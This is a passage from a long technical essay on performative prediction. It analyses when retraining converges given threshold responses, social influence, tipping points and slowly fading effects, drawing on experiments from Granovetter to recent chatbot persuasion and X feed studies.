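Let the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 stars and a standard deviation of s stars. When the prediction rises by a small amount δ, the share of viewers who switch is at most the peak density times δ. Each switch moves a rating by one star, so

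ε = 1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/s.

The condition for squared error holds when s = 1, which gives ε = 0.4, but fails when s = 0.25, which gives ε = 1.6. It starts to fail when the standard deviation falls to about 0.4 stars. ε is proportional to the size of the jump, so with half-star jumps the condition would hold down to a standard deviation of about 0.2 stars. A real audience is finite, so its average still moves in steps, but with 10,000 viewers each step is only 0.0001 stars.

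With s = 0.25, retraining moves the prediction away from 3.5 until it settles at about 3.03 or 3.97, depending on where it starts. If viewers instead switch from 4 stars to 3 when the prediction passes their threshold, the prediction alternates between about 3.03 and 3.97. With s = 1, it settles at 3.5 whichever way viewers switch.

The cut-off calculation works the same way. An applicant whose score is just within reach of the cut-off jumps by r points, but applicants start from different scores, so only a few are at that point for any given cut-off. When responses are noisy, applicants also differ in where they think the cut-off is.

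Personalisation can undo some of this averaging. Thresholds might have a standard deviation of 1 star across all viewers but only 0.25 within groups that a service can tell apart. If the service gives each group its own prediction, each group has a slope of up to 1.6, compared with 0.4 for the whole audience when everyone sees the same prediction. The calculation also assumes that thresholds are fixed. If they depend on what other people do, one person's jump can cause another's.

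There is little direct evidence on how widely people's thresholds are spread. In the joke experiment, average ratings formed a nearly straight line, which is consistent with a wide spread. The Kenyan estimates show that people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour, so their thresholds for deciding that a reward is worth the effort should also vary.

### When the system itself makes the jump

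Some jumps in outcomes come from the system's own rule rather than from how people respond. Suppose a search engine orders pages by their predicted relevance, and users click on the first result 30% of the time and the second 15%, whichever pages these are. If the top two pages have predictions of 0.71 and 0.70, a tiny change in the model can swap them. Each page's click rate then changes by 15 percentage points, although users respond to position exactly as before.

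Across many searches, these swaps average out as personal thresholds do. Suppose the difference between the top two predictions, taking the pages in a fixed order, is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. A change that shifts every difference by 0.01 will swap the top two results in about 2% of searches. On average, the click rate of the page that was in first place then falls by only 0.3 percentage points. But this averaging doesn't help a model with a separate parameter for every page in every search, because changing one parameter can swap one pair on its own.

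The swap may still do little harm to convergence. If the engine uses clicks as a direct measure of relevance, whichever page comes first gets more clicks and stays first. Both orders are then stable, and retraining keeps the one it started with, even if users would prefer the other.

Schools that help students who score below a cut-off can face the opposite problem. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%, and this help adds 5 percentage points. If a student has a 78% chance without help and the model predicts 78%, the student gets help and the chance rises to 83%. A model retrained on similar students then predicts 83%, so the school withdraws the help and the chance falls back to 78%. No single prediction is stable for students whose chance without help is between 75% and 80%. This is a small version of the example where the outcome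 jumps at one half.

Whether the distribution map as a whole jumps depends on how the model groups students. If predictions are spread out, with 1% of students in each percentage point near the cut-off, shifting all predictions by one point changes whether about 1% of students get help, and the overall graduation rate changes by only 0.05 points. If thousands of students have the same prediction, or if the model can change one type of student's prediction separately, the map still jumps. A jump in graduation at the cut-off therefore does not by itself show that the sensitivity assumption fails.

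Farina and Perdomo use Wisconsin's public schools as their real-world example of such a jump. The state's early warning system predicts whether middle school students will graduate from high school on time, so that staff can help those at risk. They cite a 2025 paper by Perdomo and others to state that the probability of graduating jumps at the cut-off and is much higher for students at or below it, presumably among students close to it.

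Perdomo and colleagues had earlier examined more than a decade of data with the state's education department, in work that forms part of Perdomo's 2023 doctoral thesis. They found no evidence that making the predictions available had improved graduation rates, although the predictions were highly accurate. The thesis describes the risk scores as "not performative". This doesn't rule out a small improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the very large jump that Farina and Perdomo describe. The Wisconsin case is therefore weak evidence that cut-offs cause discontinuities in practice.

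The thesis attributes the lack of improvement to differences between schools. Most of the variation in students' chances of graduating came from differences in their schools' resources and wealth. Within a school, individual performance made almost no difference. If so, telling staff which students were at risk may have given them little they could act on. Perdomo argues that a good early warning system should produce self-negating predictions, with each warning leading to help that proves it wrong. Such a system would be better for students, but retraining it would be more likely to produce the alternation between 78% and 83%.

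## What changes when people influence one another?

The calculations so far mostly assume that each person responds independently. But people read each other's reviews, watch what their friends watch and vote on comments that already have votes. A new model therefore affects each user both directly and through its effects on other users. A trial that gives the model to only a few people misses most of the indirect effect.

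### From an individual slope to a population slope

Suppose a film service's users respond both to the displayed prediction m and to the average rating ȳ. User i gives

yᵢ = μᵢ + sm + Jȳ,

where s is the direct response slope and J is the number of stars a user adds when the average rating rises by one star. Averaging over all users gives ȳ = μ + sm + Jȳ. If J is below 1, this means that

ȳ = (μ + sm)/(1 − J).

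The population slope is therefore s/(1 − J). With s = 0.2 and J = 0.5, raising the prediction by one star first adds 0.2 stars to everyone's rating. Users then respond to one another's higher ratings by adding another 0.1, then 0.05, and so on, for a total of 0.4 stars.

The population slope grows quickly as J approaches 1. With the same s of 0.2, it reaches 1 at J = 0.8 and 2 at J = 0.9. The service's retraining converges only if the population slope is between −1 and 1, which for a positive s requires s + J < 1. When J is close to 1, even a weak individual response can prevent convergence. If J is 1 or more, each round of influence is at least as large as the one before, and ratings move until they reach the end of the scale.

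Social influence can also weaken a response. If people prefer to differ from the crowd, J is negative. For example, J = −0.5 would reduce the slope from 0.2 to 0.13.

Making a trial larger does not solve the problem. Suppose the service raises the prediction by one star for a random half of its users, again with s = 0.2 and J = 0.5. The average rating rises by 0.2 stars. Users with the higher prediction give 0.3 stars more than before, and the others give 0.1 more because they see the higher average. The difference between the two groups is still 0.2 stars, but raising the prediction for everyone would raise the average rating by 0.4.

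The service can detect the missing part if it also leaves a separate, similar community unchanged. Users who kept the old prediction now rate 0.1 stars higher than users in that community, while their own community's average has risen by 0.2, so J = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The feed trials could not make this comparison because their browser extensions changed the feeds of scattered individuals. If J were 0.5 for political warmth, the 1.5-degree effect that Stray and colleagues found would become 3 degrees once everyone had the new feed.

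### When one person's threshold depends on another's

If people have different thresholds and decide independently, their individual jumps average out. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied the case where each person's threshold is the number of other people who must act first. In his example, a crowd of 100 includes one person who will riot even if nobody else does, one who will join after 1 other person, one after 2 others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts rioting, the second joins, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

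Suppose someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

Two crowds from the same city could differ in this way by chance. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with these thresholds, 37% will contain nobody willing to start rioting. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds will therefore produce no more than one rioter.

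A smooth distribution of thresholds can produce a jump too. When Granovetter gave his crowd normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six as he increased the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

Such a jump could make a film service's trial of a new model very misleading. Suppose people watch a film once the share of other users watching it reaches their threshold. Thresholds have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and about 4% of users are watching. The new model displays a slightly higher prediction, which lowers the threshold of each user who sees it by one percentage point. In a trial on a few users, about 4.8% of them would watch, because the share of other users watching would still be about 4%. If every user got the new model, the extra viewers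 would keep attracting more until almost everyone was watching.

In this example, J is the percentage of users who start watching when the audience grows by one point. It is about 0.7 when 4% are watching, and the audience jumps when J reaches 1. J stays below 1 at every audience size only if the thresholds have a standard deviation of at least about 40 points, so thresholds that look widely spread may still allow a jump.

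Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added random errors to Granovetter's model, so that simulated people sometimes acted too early or too late. They drew groups of 100 from a population with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of 3%, virtually all reached it within 25 steps. When too few people had joined to meet anyone else's threshold, someone would eventually join by mistake, which could allow participation to keep growing. Errors helped much less in groups of ten, and outcomes remained hard to predict in groups with too few people willing to go first.

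Errors like these make a large population's response depend less on any one person, but they do not make it smooth. They have roughly the same effect as widening the spread of thresholds from 12 points to about 15. The response would still jump, but at a mean threshold of about 29 instead of 25.

### One model, several outcomes

With strong conformity, the same model can also produce more than one outcome. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) studied people who choose between two options and want to match the average choice. Once social influence is strong enough, more than one average is self-consistent, meaning that if people expect it, their choices produce it.

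Suppose film viewers vote thumbs up or thumbs down, and let x be the share voting up minus the share voting down. A simple version of the model is

x = tanh(h + Jx),

where h is the push from the displayed prediction and from the film's own appeal. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre. With h = 0 and J = 0.5, the only solution is x = 0, so half of the viewers approve. With J = 1.5, an even split is still a solution, but any small departure from it grows. Approval then ends up at either 93% or 7%, although the film, the viewers and the prediction are the same in both cases.

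The distribution map should give one distribution for each model, but here there are two, and which one occurs depends on the audience's past. Suppose approval is at 7% and the service gradually raises h. Approval climbs to 21% as h approaches 0.21, then jumps to 96%. If the service then lowers h, approval is still 93% when h reaches zero. It falls gradually to about 79% as h approaches −0.21, then drops to 4%. The response is therefore both stateful and discontinuous.

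Retraining can still settle in such a population. If a higher prediction raises h, a service that starts with an approving audience will predict approval, and that prediction will help to maintain the approval. The result is stable, but it may depend more on the first few votes than on the film.

When viewers react against predictions, conformity can instead keep retraining from converging. Suppose the service predicts m, on the same scale as x, and h = −0.5m. Without social influence, each round of retraining would at least halve the error. With J = 1.5, an approving audience leads the service to predict approval, which lowers h enough to turn the audience against the film. The next model predicts disapproval, which raises h enough to make the audience approve again. Approval eventually alternates between about 98% and 2%.

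### Eight audiences for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether separate audiences would make the same songs popular. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate groups, or "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

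The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first version showed the songs in a random order for each participant. The second listed them in order of downloads, which made popular songs more prominent.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's market share also varied more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second version. Quality still mattered, if popularity in the independent group is a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise almost any result was possible.

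The second version resembles a very simple recommender that updates its ranking after every download. Its eight copies started with the same songs and the same rule but ended with different rankings. A company that ran only one copy would see one set of hits and could easily conclude that it had discovered what people liked.

These results are good evidence that history matters, but they do not establish that each world had several resting points in Brock and Durlauf's sense. Early random differences can persist even without a tipping point, especially when the numbers are small. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, participants in the social worlds of the first version made 6,626 downloads, only about 17 per song in each world. The supplement also reports that overall inequality and unpredictability changed little as more people took part, so a somewhat larger audience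 probably would not have removed the differences.

It is also unclear how much of the larger effect in the second version came from people following others, because songs at the top of a list get more attention whatever the reason for their position. The participants differed too, with 36% female in the first version and 74% in the second. The experiment does not give a value for J, which would require knowing how much one more download by others changed a person's chance of downloading the song.

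### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested a much smaller intervention on a real news-aggregation website. They gave some comments one artificial up-vote and others one artificial down-vote, and compared them with comments they left alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

The planted up-vote made positive votes 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. The down-vote had no comparable effect, because other users corrected it. Taylor (2013) concludes in his website summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that seeing earlier ratings creates path dependence.

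This asymmetry matters even for a service whose errors cancel out on average. Suppose half of its errors act like the planted up-vote and half like the down-vote. If the first half raise ratings by 25% and users fully correct the others, ratings will be 12.5% too high on average. In a trial that tested only downward errors, users would appear to fix the service's mistakes.

The 25% increase in the final rating shows that one planted vote did not usually set off a runaway process on this site. Users might have been far from a tipping point, or readers might have moved on to newer comments before more votes could accumulate. The increase is not a response slope, because the planted vote was not a prediction of the final rating.

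### When a minority overturns a convention

The clearest experimental evidence of a jump comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of group members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Everyone then changed partners, and each group soon settled on a single name.

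The researchers then added people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional committed person made the difference between failure and success.

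The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. The share of other participants using the new name rose from 6% on average in the failed groups to at least 72% in the successful ones. If the whole rise happened between 21% and 25%, the slope was about 16. Ten groups are too few to distinguish a jump from a very steep curve, but even a steep curve would violate the slope condition if a model's predictions had the same effect.

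Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people choose whichever name would have earned them more in their recent rounds. Someone who happens to meet several committed people in a row switches, and their next partners meet one more person using the new name. In the model, the tipping point is larger when people remember more rounds, but it stays well below 50% even when they remember over 100. The researchers don't expect the tipping point to be 25% in every setting.

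Later laboratory studies have tested other routes to a tipping point. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences change gradually while pressure to conform holds the old norm in place. This is closer to what happens when a service updates its model a little at a time, because it doesn't require a committed minority. According to a VoxEU column on the study, a norm may persist after the attitudes behind it have changed. A service that observed only behaviour would then detect almost no response to a series of updates, even if the next one could cause a large change.

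### How close are real populations to tipping?

Few studies estimate J for the ratings, clicks and purchases that services train on, so the best estimates come from other kinds of behaviour. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) compares how strongly people's characteristics predict behaviour for individuals and for groups. If people influence one another, the relationship should be stronger for groups. The ratio of the group relationship to the individual one is the *social multiplier*, which is about 1/(1 − J) in large groups.

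The table converts their estimates into J, assuming that everyone in a group influences everyone else equally. The last column gives 1 − J, the value at which a positive individual slope would be too large for retraining to converge.

| Behaviour | Group | Multiplier | J | Limit on individual slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups at Dartmouth College | Floors of 8 students | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
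| Joining social groups at Dartmouth College | Dormitories of 28 students | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Crime | US counties | 1.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Crime | US states | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Crime | Whole country | 8.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The Dartmouth estimates are more reliable than the crime estimates because the college assigned roommates at random. The crime estimates may partly reflect similar people living near one another, and Glaeser and colleagues say they don't necessarily believe the levels of influence these estimates imply. But if influence does cross county lines, even a trial that assigned whole counties to different models would underestimate the national response.

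How strongly people influence one another also depends on the behaviour. The same Dartmouth students had only weak effects on one another's academic achievement. Angrist, an economist who reviewed research on peer effects, is more sceptical in general. He argues that the strongest studies, which vary people's peers independently of their own characteristics, have found "little in the way of socially significant causal effects". This finding is evidence against assuming a high J wherever friends behave alike, since people often choose friends who are already like them.

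For some behaviours, J may be high enough to produce several outcomes. Bisin, Moro and Topa estimated a model of teenage smoking in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies with Social Interactions*. They found strong influence within schools and among friends, and they found that multiple equilibria were pervasive. But they inferred these equilibria from the fitted model and did not observe the same school settling at two different smoking rates, so the finding depends on whether the model describes teenagers' choices correctly.

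Tipping experiments are a poor guide to how common tipping is, because they give participants a strong reason to conform. In the naming experiment, one name was as good as another, and participants earned money only by matching their partners. Someone choosing a film to watch alone gains much less from agreeing with other people. A messaging app is closer to the experiment, since it is little use to someone whose friends don't have it.

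The rating experiments had people judge programmes and jokes on their own, so their slopes leave out most social influence. The slope for jokes was 0.35. If J were 0.56, as in the Dartmouth dormitories, the population slope would be 0.80, and it would reach 1 at J = 0.65. Retraining would still converge at the Dartmouth value, but about a third of the starting error would remain after five rounds, compared with 0.5% without social influence. A joke-rating site probably has a lower J than a dormitory where students decide which groups to join, although the site can raise J by displaying other users' ratings.

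## What happens when responses accumulate over time?

People respond to their own past as well as to one another. If a film service shows someone crime films for a year, that person may come to prefer them and keep preferring them after the service changes its model. The distribution map depends only on the current model, so it can't describe such a stateful response.

### A taste that fades slowly

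Suppose a film service tracks how much its users like crime films, and let x be the number of stars by which their average liking exceeds its usual level. From one round of retraining to the next, users keep a share a of x. They also gain b times the prediction m, measured from the same level, because a service that predicts a strong liking shows them more crime films:

xₜ = axₜ₋₁ + bmₜ.

The service trains each model on the latest ratings, so mₜ = xₜ₋₁, and each round multiplies x by a + b. For positive a and b, retraining converges only if a + b is below 1. Each round, users lose a share 1 − a of any unusual liking and the service restores a share b, so convergence requires the service to restore less than users lose.

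Let b be 0.05, and suppose a hit series raises x by one star. If a is 0.9, half of the extra liking would fade in 6.6 rounds without the service. With the service, 95% remains after each round, so half fades in 13.5 rounds. If a is 0.95, half would fade in 13.5 rounds without the service. With it, a + b is 1, and the extra star never fades because the service predicts it correctly every round. If a is 0.96, the extra liking grows by 1% a round, doubling about every 70 rounds until ratings reach the end of the scale.

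If a is 0.9 and the service keeps its prediction a star higher, the average liking rises by 0.05 stars in the first round, by another 0.045 in the second, and so on towards a total of 0.5 stars. A short trial would miss most of this rise. The long-run slope is b/(1 − a), which has the same form as the population slope under social influence and is below 1 exactly when a + b is. If users also add J stars for each star in the average rating, the condition becomes a + b + J < 1. A memory of 0.6, a social influence of 0.3 and a response of 0.15 would together prevent convergence, although any two of them would not.

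### The transition map

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give a general theory of such responses. They replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, which takes the previous data as an input along with the current model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Retraining now has to settle on a *stable pair*, a model and a distribution that leave each other unchanged. The model must be the best fit to the distribution, and deploying the model again must reproduce the distribution. The sensitivity assumption limits the effect of both inputs:

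W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

If the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair whenever

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

For squared error on a single number, β equals γ, so ε must be below ½, whereas the original theorem allowed any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues use an example to show that the stricter limit is necessary. Their example matches the film service when a and b both equal ε. Each round then multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε, so retraining fails to converge for any ε above ½.

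The condition comes from comparing two services with identical users but different histories. Here, a is an upper bound on the effect of the previous data, and b is an upper bound on the effect of the model.

1. Suppose their latest data lie a distance W apart. By the argument behind Theorem 3.5, the models they train on those data differ by at most (β/γ)W.
2. In the next round, the difference in history contributes at most aW to the new distance, and the difference in models contributes at most b(β/γ)W.
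3. The two services therefore draw together if a + bβ/γ is below 1.

Setting a to zero gives the original condition, and setting both constants to ε gives the condition of Brown and colleagues. Using one constant for both makes the condition stricter than necessary when people remember a lot but respond weakly. For example, if a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, ε has to be at least 0.9, so their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, even though retraining does converge.

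The theory guarantees convergence only when the effects of earlier models on the data fade. Its convergence condition implies that ε is below 1, and Brown and colleagues prove that repeatedly deploying any one model then brings the data to the same distribution, whatever came before. A service could therefore return to its old data distribution by redeploying the old model and waiting. When ε is 1 or more, the data may never settle, even if the service stops retraining. Brown and colleagues also warn that there is no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is.

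Long memory also makes convergence weaker evidence of accuracy. For ε below 1, Brown and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. The optimal model has the lowest loss once the data have settled. The bound is about 0.2L/γ at ε = 0.1 and 1.6L/γ at ε = 0.45, so a service whose users remember more may settle much further from the optimal model.

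### Slow responses that do no harm

A slow response doesn't have to accumulate. In another example from Brown and colleagues, a share δ of the population adapts to the current model each round while everyone else stays the same. If users who have adapted respond with a slope of s, then a = 1 − δ and b = δs, so a + b is below 1 exactly when s is below 1, which is also the condition for users who respond at once. When δ is small, the population keeps most of its earlier behavior, but its response each round is proportionally weak, so the slowness only delays convergence.

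Information can also reach people at different speeds. Brown and colleagues consider several groups, the first of which responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, because no group still responds to an old model after a fixed number of rounds.

They tested this with three copies of the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used, one for each group. At response strengths of 1 and 25, a lender that waited three rounds before each retraining, so that all the groups could catch up, needed fewer retrainings than one that retrained every round, but more rounds in total. Below a strength of 75, both lenders reached high accuracy long before their models stopped changing, so a lender that cares mainly about accuracy may not need full convergence. At a strength of 25, the best-informed group also received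 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the worst-informed group when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. As in the original simulation, the program determined how applicants responded.

### How often should a service retrain?

The share a that people keep from one round to the next depends on how long a round lasts. A liking that halves every 16 weeks keeps 83% of its value over a month, 96% over a week and 99.4% over a day. The gain b must then stay below about 0.17 for a service that retrains monthly, 0.04 for one that retrains weekly and 0.006 for one that retrains daily.

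Whether retraining less often helps depends on how people encounter the model's predictions. Suppose the service emails everyone a list of predictions each time it deploys a new model, shows no predictions at other times, and collects ratings straight after the email. The gain is 0.05 per deployment, however long the service waits between deployments. With weekly retraining, a + b is about 1.01, so any unusual liking grows, but with monthly retraining a + b falls to 0.88 and the liking fades.

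Most services show predictions all the time, so people keep responding to the old model while the service waits. If it holds each model for k weeks, with a and b measured per week, each retraining multiplies x by

aᵏ + (1 − aᵏ) × b/(1 − a).

This is a weighted average of 1 and the long-run slope, so for positive b it is below 1 exactly when the long-run slope is. Retraining less often therefore won't make a service converge if it would fail to do so with weekly retraining, and it makes little difference to a service that would converge anyway. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, 81% of an unusual liking remains after four weekly retrainings, compared with 83% after one retraining at the end of those four weeks.

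If people react against predictions, waiting longer between retrainings can prevent convergence. With a = 0.9 and b = −0.15, weekly retraining multiplies x by 0.75, so it converges. If the service instead waits for its data to settle, people have time to react fully, and the long-run slope is −1.5. Even with a wait of only 20 weeks, each retraining multiplies x by about −1.2, so the predictions swing further each time. Brown and colleagues prove that waiting for the data to settle leads to a stable pair under suitable limits on sensitivity, but this example is far outside those limits because its ε must be at least 0.9.

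### Policies in an environment that shifts gradually

In Mandal and colleagues' theory of performative reinforcement learning, rewards and transition probabilities depend on the current policy but not on earlier ones. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, extend the theory to users who adjust to a platform over time. Each round's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the new policy and on the previous round's rewards and transition probabilities.

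Unlike Brown and colleagues, they limit the two influences separately. The limit on the policy's influence is again b, and the limit on the previous environment's influence is a. Both must be below 1. If the platform then keeps one policy, its environment approaches a single long-run state that doesn't depend on where it began.

Repeated retraining still needs a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure, and long memory makes the required penalty larger. The bound grows in proportion to

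S^(5/2)/((1 − a)(1 − κ)⁴),

where S is the number of states and κ the discount factor. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies it by 50. The number of rounds within which convergence is guaranteed rises about 57-fold. If the platform waits for the environment to settle before each retraining, the required penalty is smaller by a factor of roughly b. Waiting therefore helps most when people respond weakly to the current policy and depend strongly on their past.

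A platform that waits can also use the data it collects in the meantime. Rank and colleagues propose training on samples from several rounds, with more from recent ones. If a is 0.95 and each round contributes 10% more samples than the one before, a platform that waits for many rounds needs about an eleventh as many samples per round as it would using the last round alone. In their simulation, one program proposed moves in a grid world and a second program overrode some of them. In each round, the second program shifted its behaviour only part of the way towards its preferred response. The method that combined several rounds of data converged fastest.

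Rank and colleagues expect strong dependence on the past in many applications because environments usually change slowly, but they don't measure this dependence in people. Their theory also inherits the assumption that memory fades, which would fail for the strongly conforming film audiences in Brock and Durlauf's model.

### How quickly does influence fade?

The share a is easier to estimate from existing trials than the gain b because it is a ratio of the same effect at two times, so the units cancel. A trial that measured opinions on a 100-point scale can still show how much of a change remained a month later.

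The effects of television advertising can fade very fast. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, while pollsters surveyed voters every day. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they aired, but their effect in the following week was −0.17 points. With weekly rounds, a would be close to zero.

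The effects of detailed arguments seem to last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five opinion pieces, which shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shifts persisted for at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants one month after their 2025 conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot arguing in favour of immigration immediately moved opinions by 0.363 scale points, of which 0.206 points remained after five weeks. That is 57% of the initial effect, but sampling error alone would allow anything from about 40% to 75%.

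The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. After a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). Their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Effects might therefore accumulate less for a service that trains on behaviour than the attitude results suggest, although the remaining effect on donations may not have been zero.

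*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements did not fade over two weeks. An index of how far people had moved in the chatbot's intended direction was 0.107 higher after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and 0.128 higher two weeks later. Only about 50 people took part, and the later comparison left out two outliers, so this is weak evidence that the effect grew.

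| Influence | Time since exposure | Share of first effect left | Half-life if fading were steady | Does the effect disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas television advertising | 1 week | None detectable | Under a week | Yes |
| Conversations with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% | 3 to 3.5 weeks | Too short to tell |
| Conversations about immigration | 5 weeks | 57% | 6 weeks | Too short to tell |
| Conversations in the 2026 experiments | 10 months | 15% | 16 weeks | Not within ten months |
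| Conversations about morality | 2 weeks | No decline | Cannot be estimated | Too short to tell |

The half-lives are longer when the follow-ups are longer, which suggests that fading slows down. If people kept 42% of an effect every month, only about 0.02% would remain after ten months, but 15% remained in the 2026 experiments. The experiments used different AI systems and issues, so their results aren't points on a single curve. Still, the gap is too large to be plausible if every effect fades at a constant rate.

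Suppose instead that three-quarters of each effect fades quickly, keeping 20% of its value each month, and the rest keeps 95%. About 39% of the effect would then remain after one month and 15% after ten, close to the measured values. If a model raised people's liking by 0.05 stars a month for each star of prediction, the quick part would contribute about 0.05 to the long-run slope and the slow part 0.25, for a total of 0.30. Assuming that the whole effect faded at the first month's rate would give a slope of 0.08. A one-month trial can't measure how slowly the slow part fades, even though that part provides most of the long-run response.

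None of these trials reinforced people's changed opinions between the persuasion and the follow-up. A deployed service would train on those opinions and might keep reinforcing them. In the film example with a = 0.9, this reinforcement doubled the half-life, so measuring fading without retraining can underestimate how long influence would last in use.

### Switching a feed on and off

If people kept no trace of earlier models, turning a feed algorithm off would undo the effect of turning it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both changes with 4,965 X users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

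Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect (the estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction). Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties.

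Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to changes in whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and users who switched to it were more likely to start following such accounts. Users who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the accounts a user started following on the ranked feed still affect what they see after they switch it off.

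The researchers checked this by collecting the posts that each user's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one, a relative increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the experiment. This is direct evidence against a memoryless response, because returning these users to the chronological feed would not restore the mix of posts they saw before the switch.

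The evidence that the follow lists caused the lasting change in attitudes is weaker. No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the two results come from different groups of people, who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Users of the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. The data on feeds also came from only 599 participants who installed a browser extension.

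Seven weeks is also too short to tell a permanent change from one that fades slowly. Suppose the algorithm had moved its long-term users by the same 0.12 standard deviations. If that shift had a half-life of three weeks, about 80% of it would have disappeared after seven weeks without the algorithm, and the experiment would have detected the drop. But with a half-life of more than about 19 weeks, the drop would have been within the margin of error.

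The theory of fading memory applies if users eventually unfollow the accounts they found through the algorithm. The feed then has a long memory but still has one long-run distribution for each model. If people unfollow 1% of these accounts each week, a is 0.99, the half-life is 69 weeks, and the gain b must be below 0.01. If they never unfollow them, a is 1 and the theory doesn't apply, because any positive gain is too large.

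### When repeated gains level off

Most of the persuasion trials exposed people only once, so they can't show whether a second or tenth exposure would add as much. If later exposures add less, the accumulated effect can level off at a lasting shift instead of growing without limit.

Suppose the film service's users keep 96% of any unusual liking each round but gain 0.05 × tanh(m) instead of 0.05m. Small departures from the usual liking still grow by about 1% a round. As they grow, the gain levels off while the loss keeps rising, until the two balance at about 0.89 stars above or below the usual level. Retraining converges, but the level it reaches depends on the direction of the first small departure.

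Tastes might instead move part of the way towards a prediction. Suppose users move 5% of the way to the prediction each round and a share q of the way back to their original liking. Then b is 0.05, a is 0.95 − q, and their sum is 1 − q. If q is above zero, however small, retraining ends at the original liking. If q is zero, any liking is stable, and the service can predict it exactly. A temporary promotion could then change users' taste permanently without producing an error that the service would notice.

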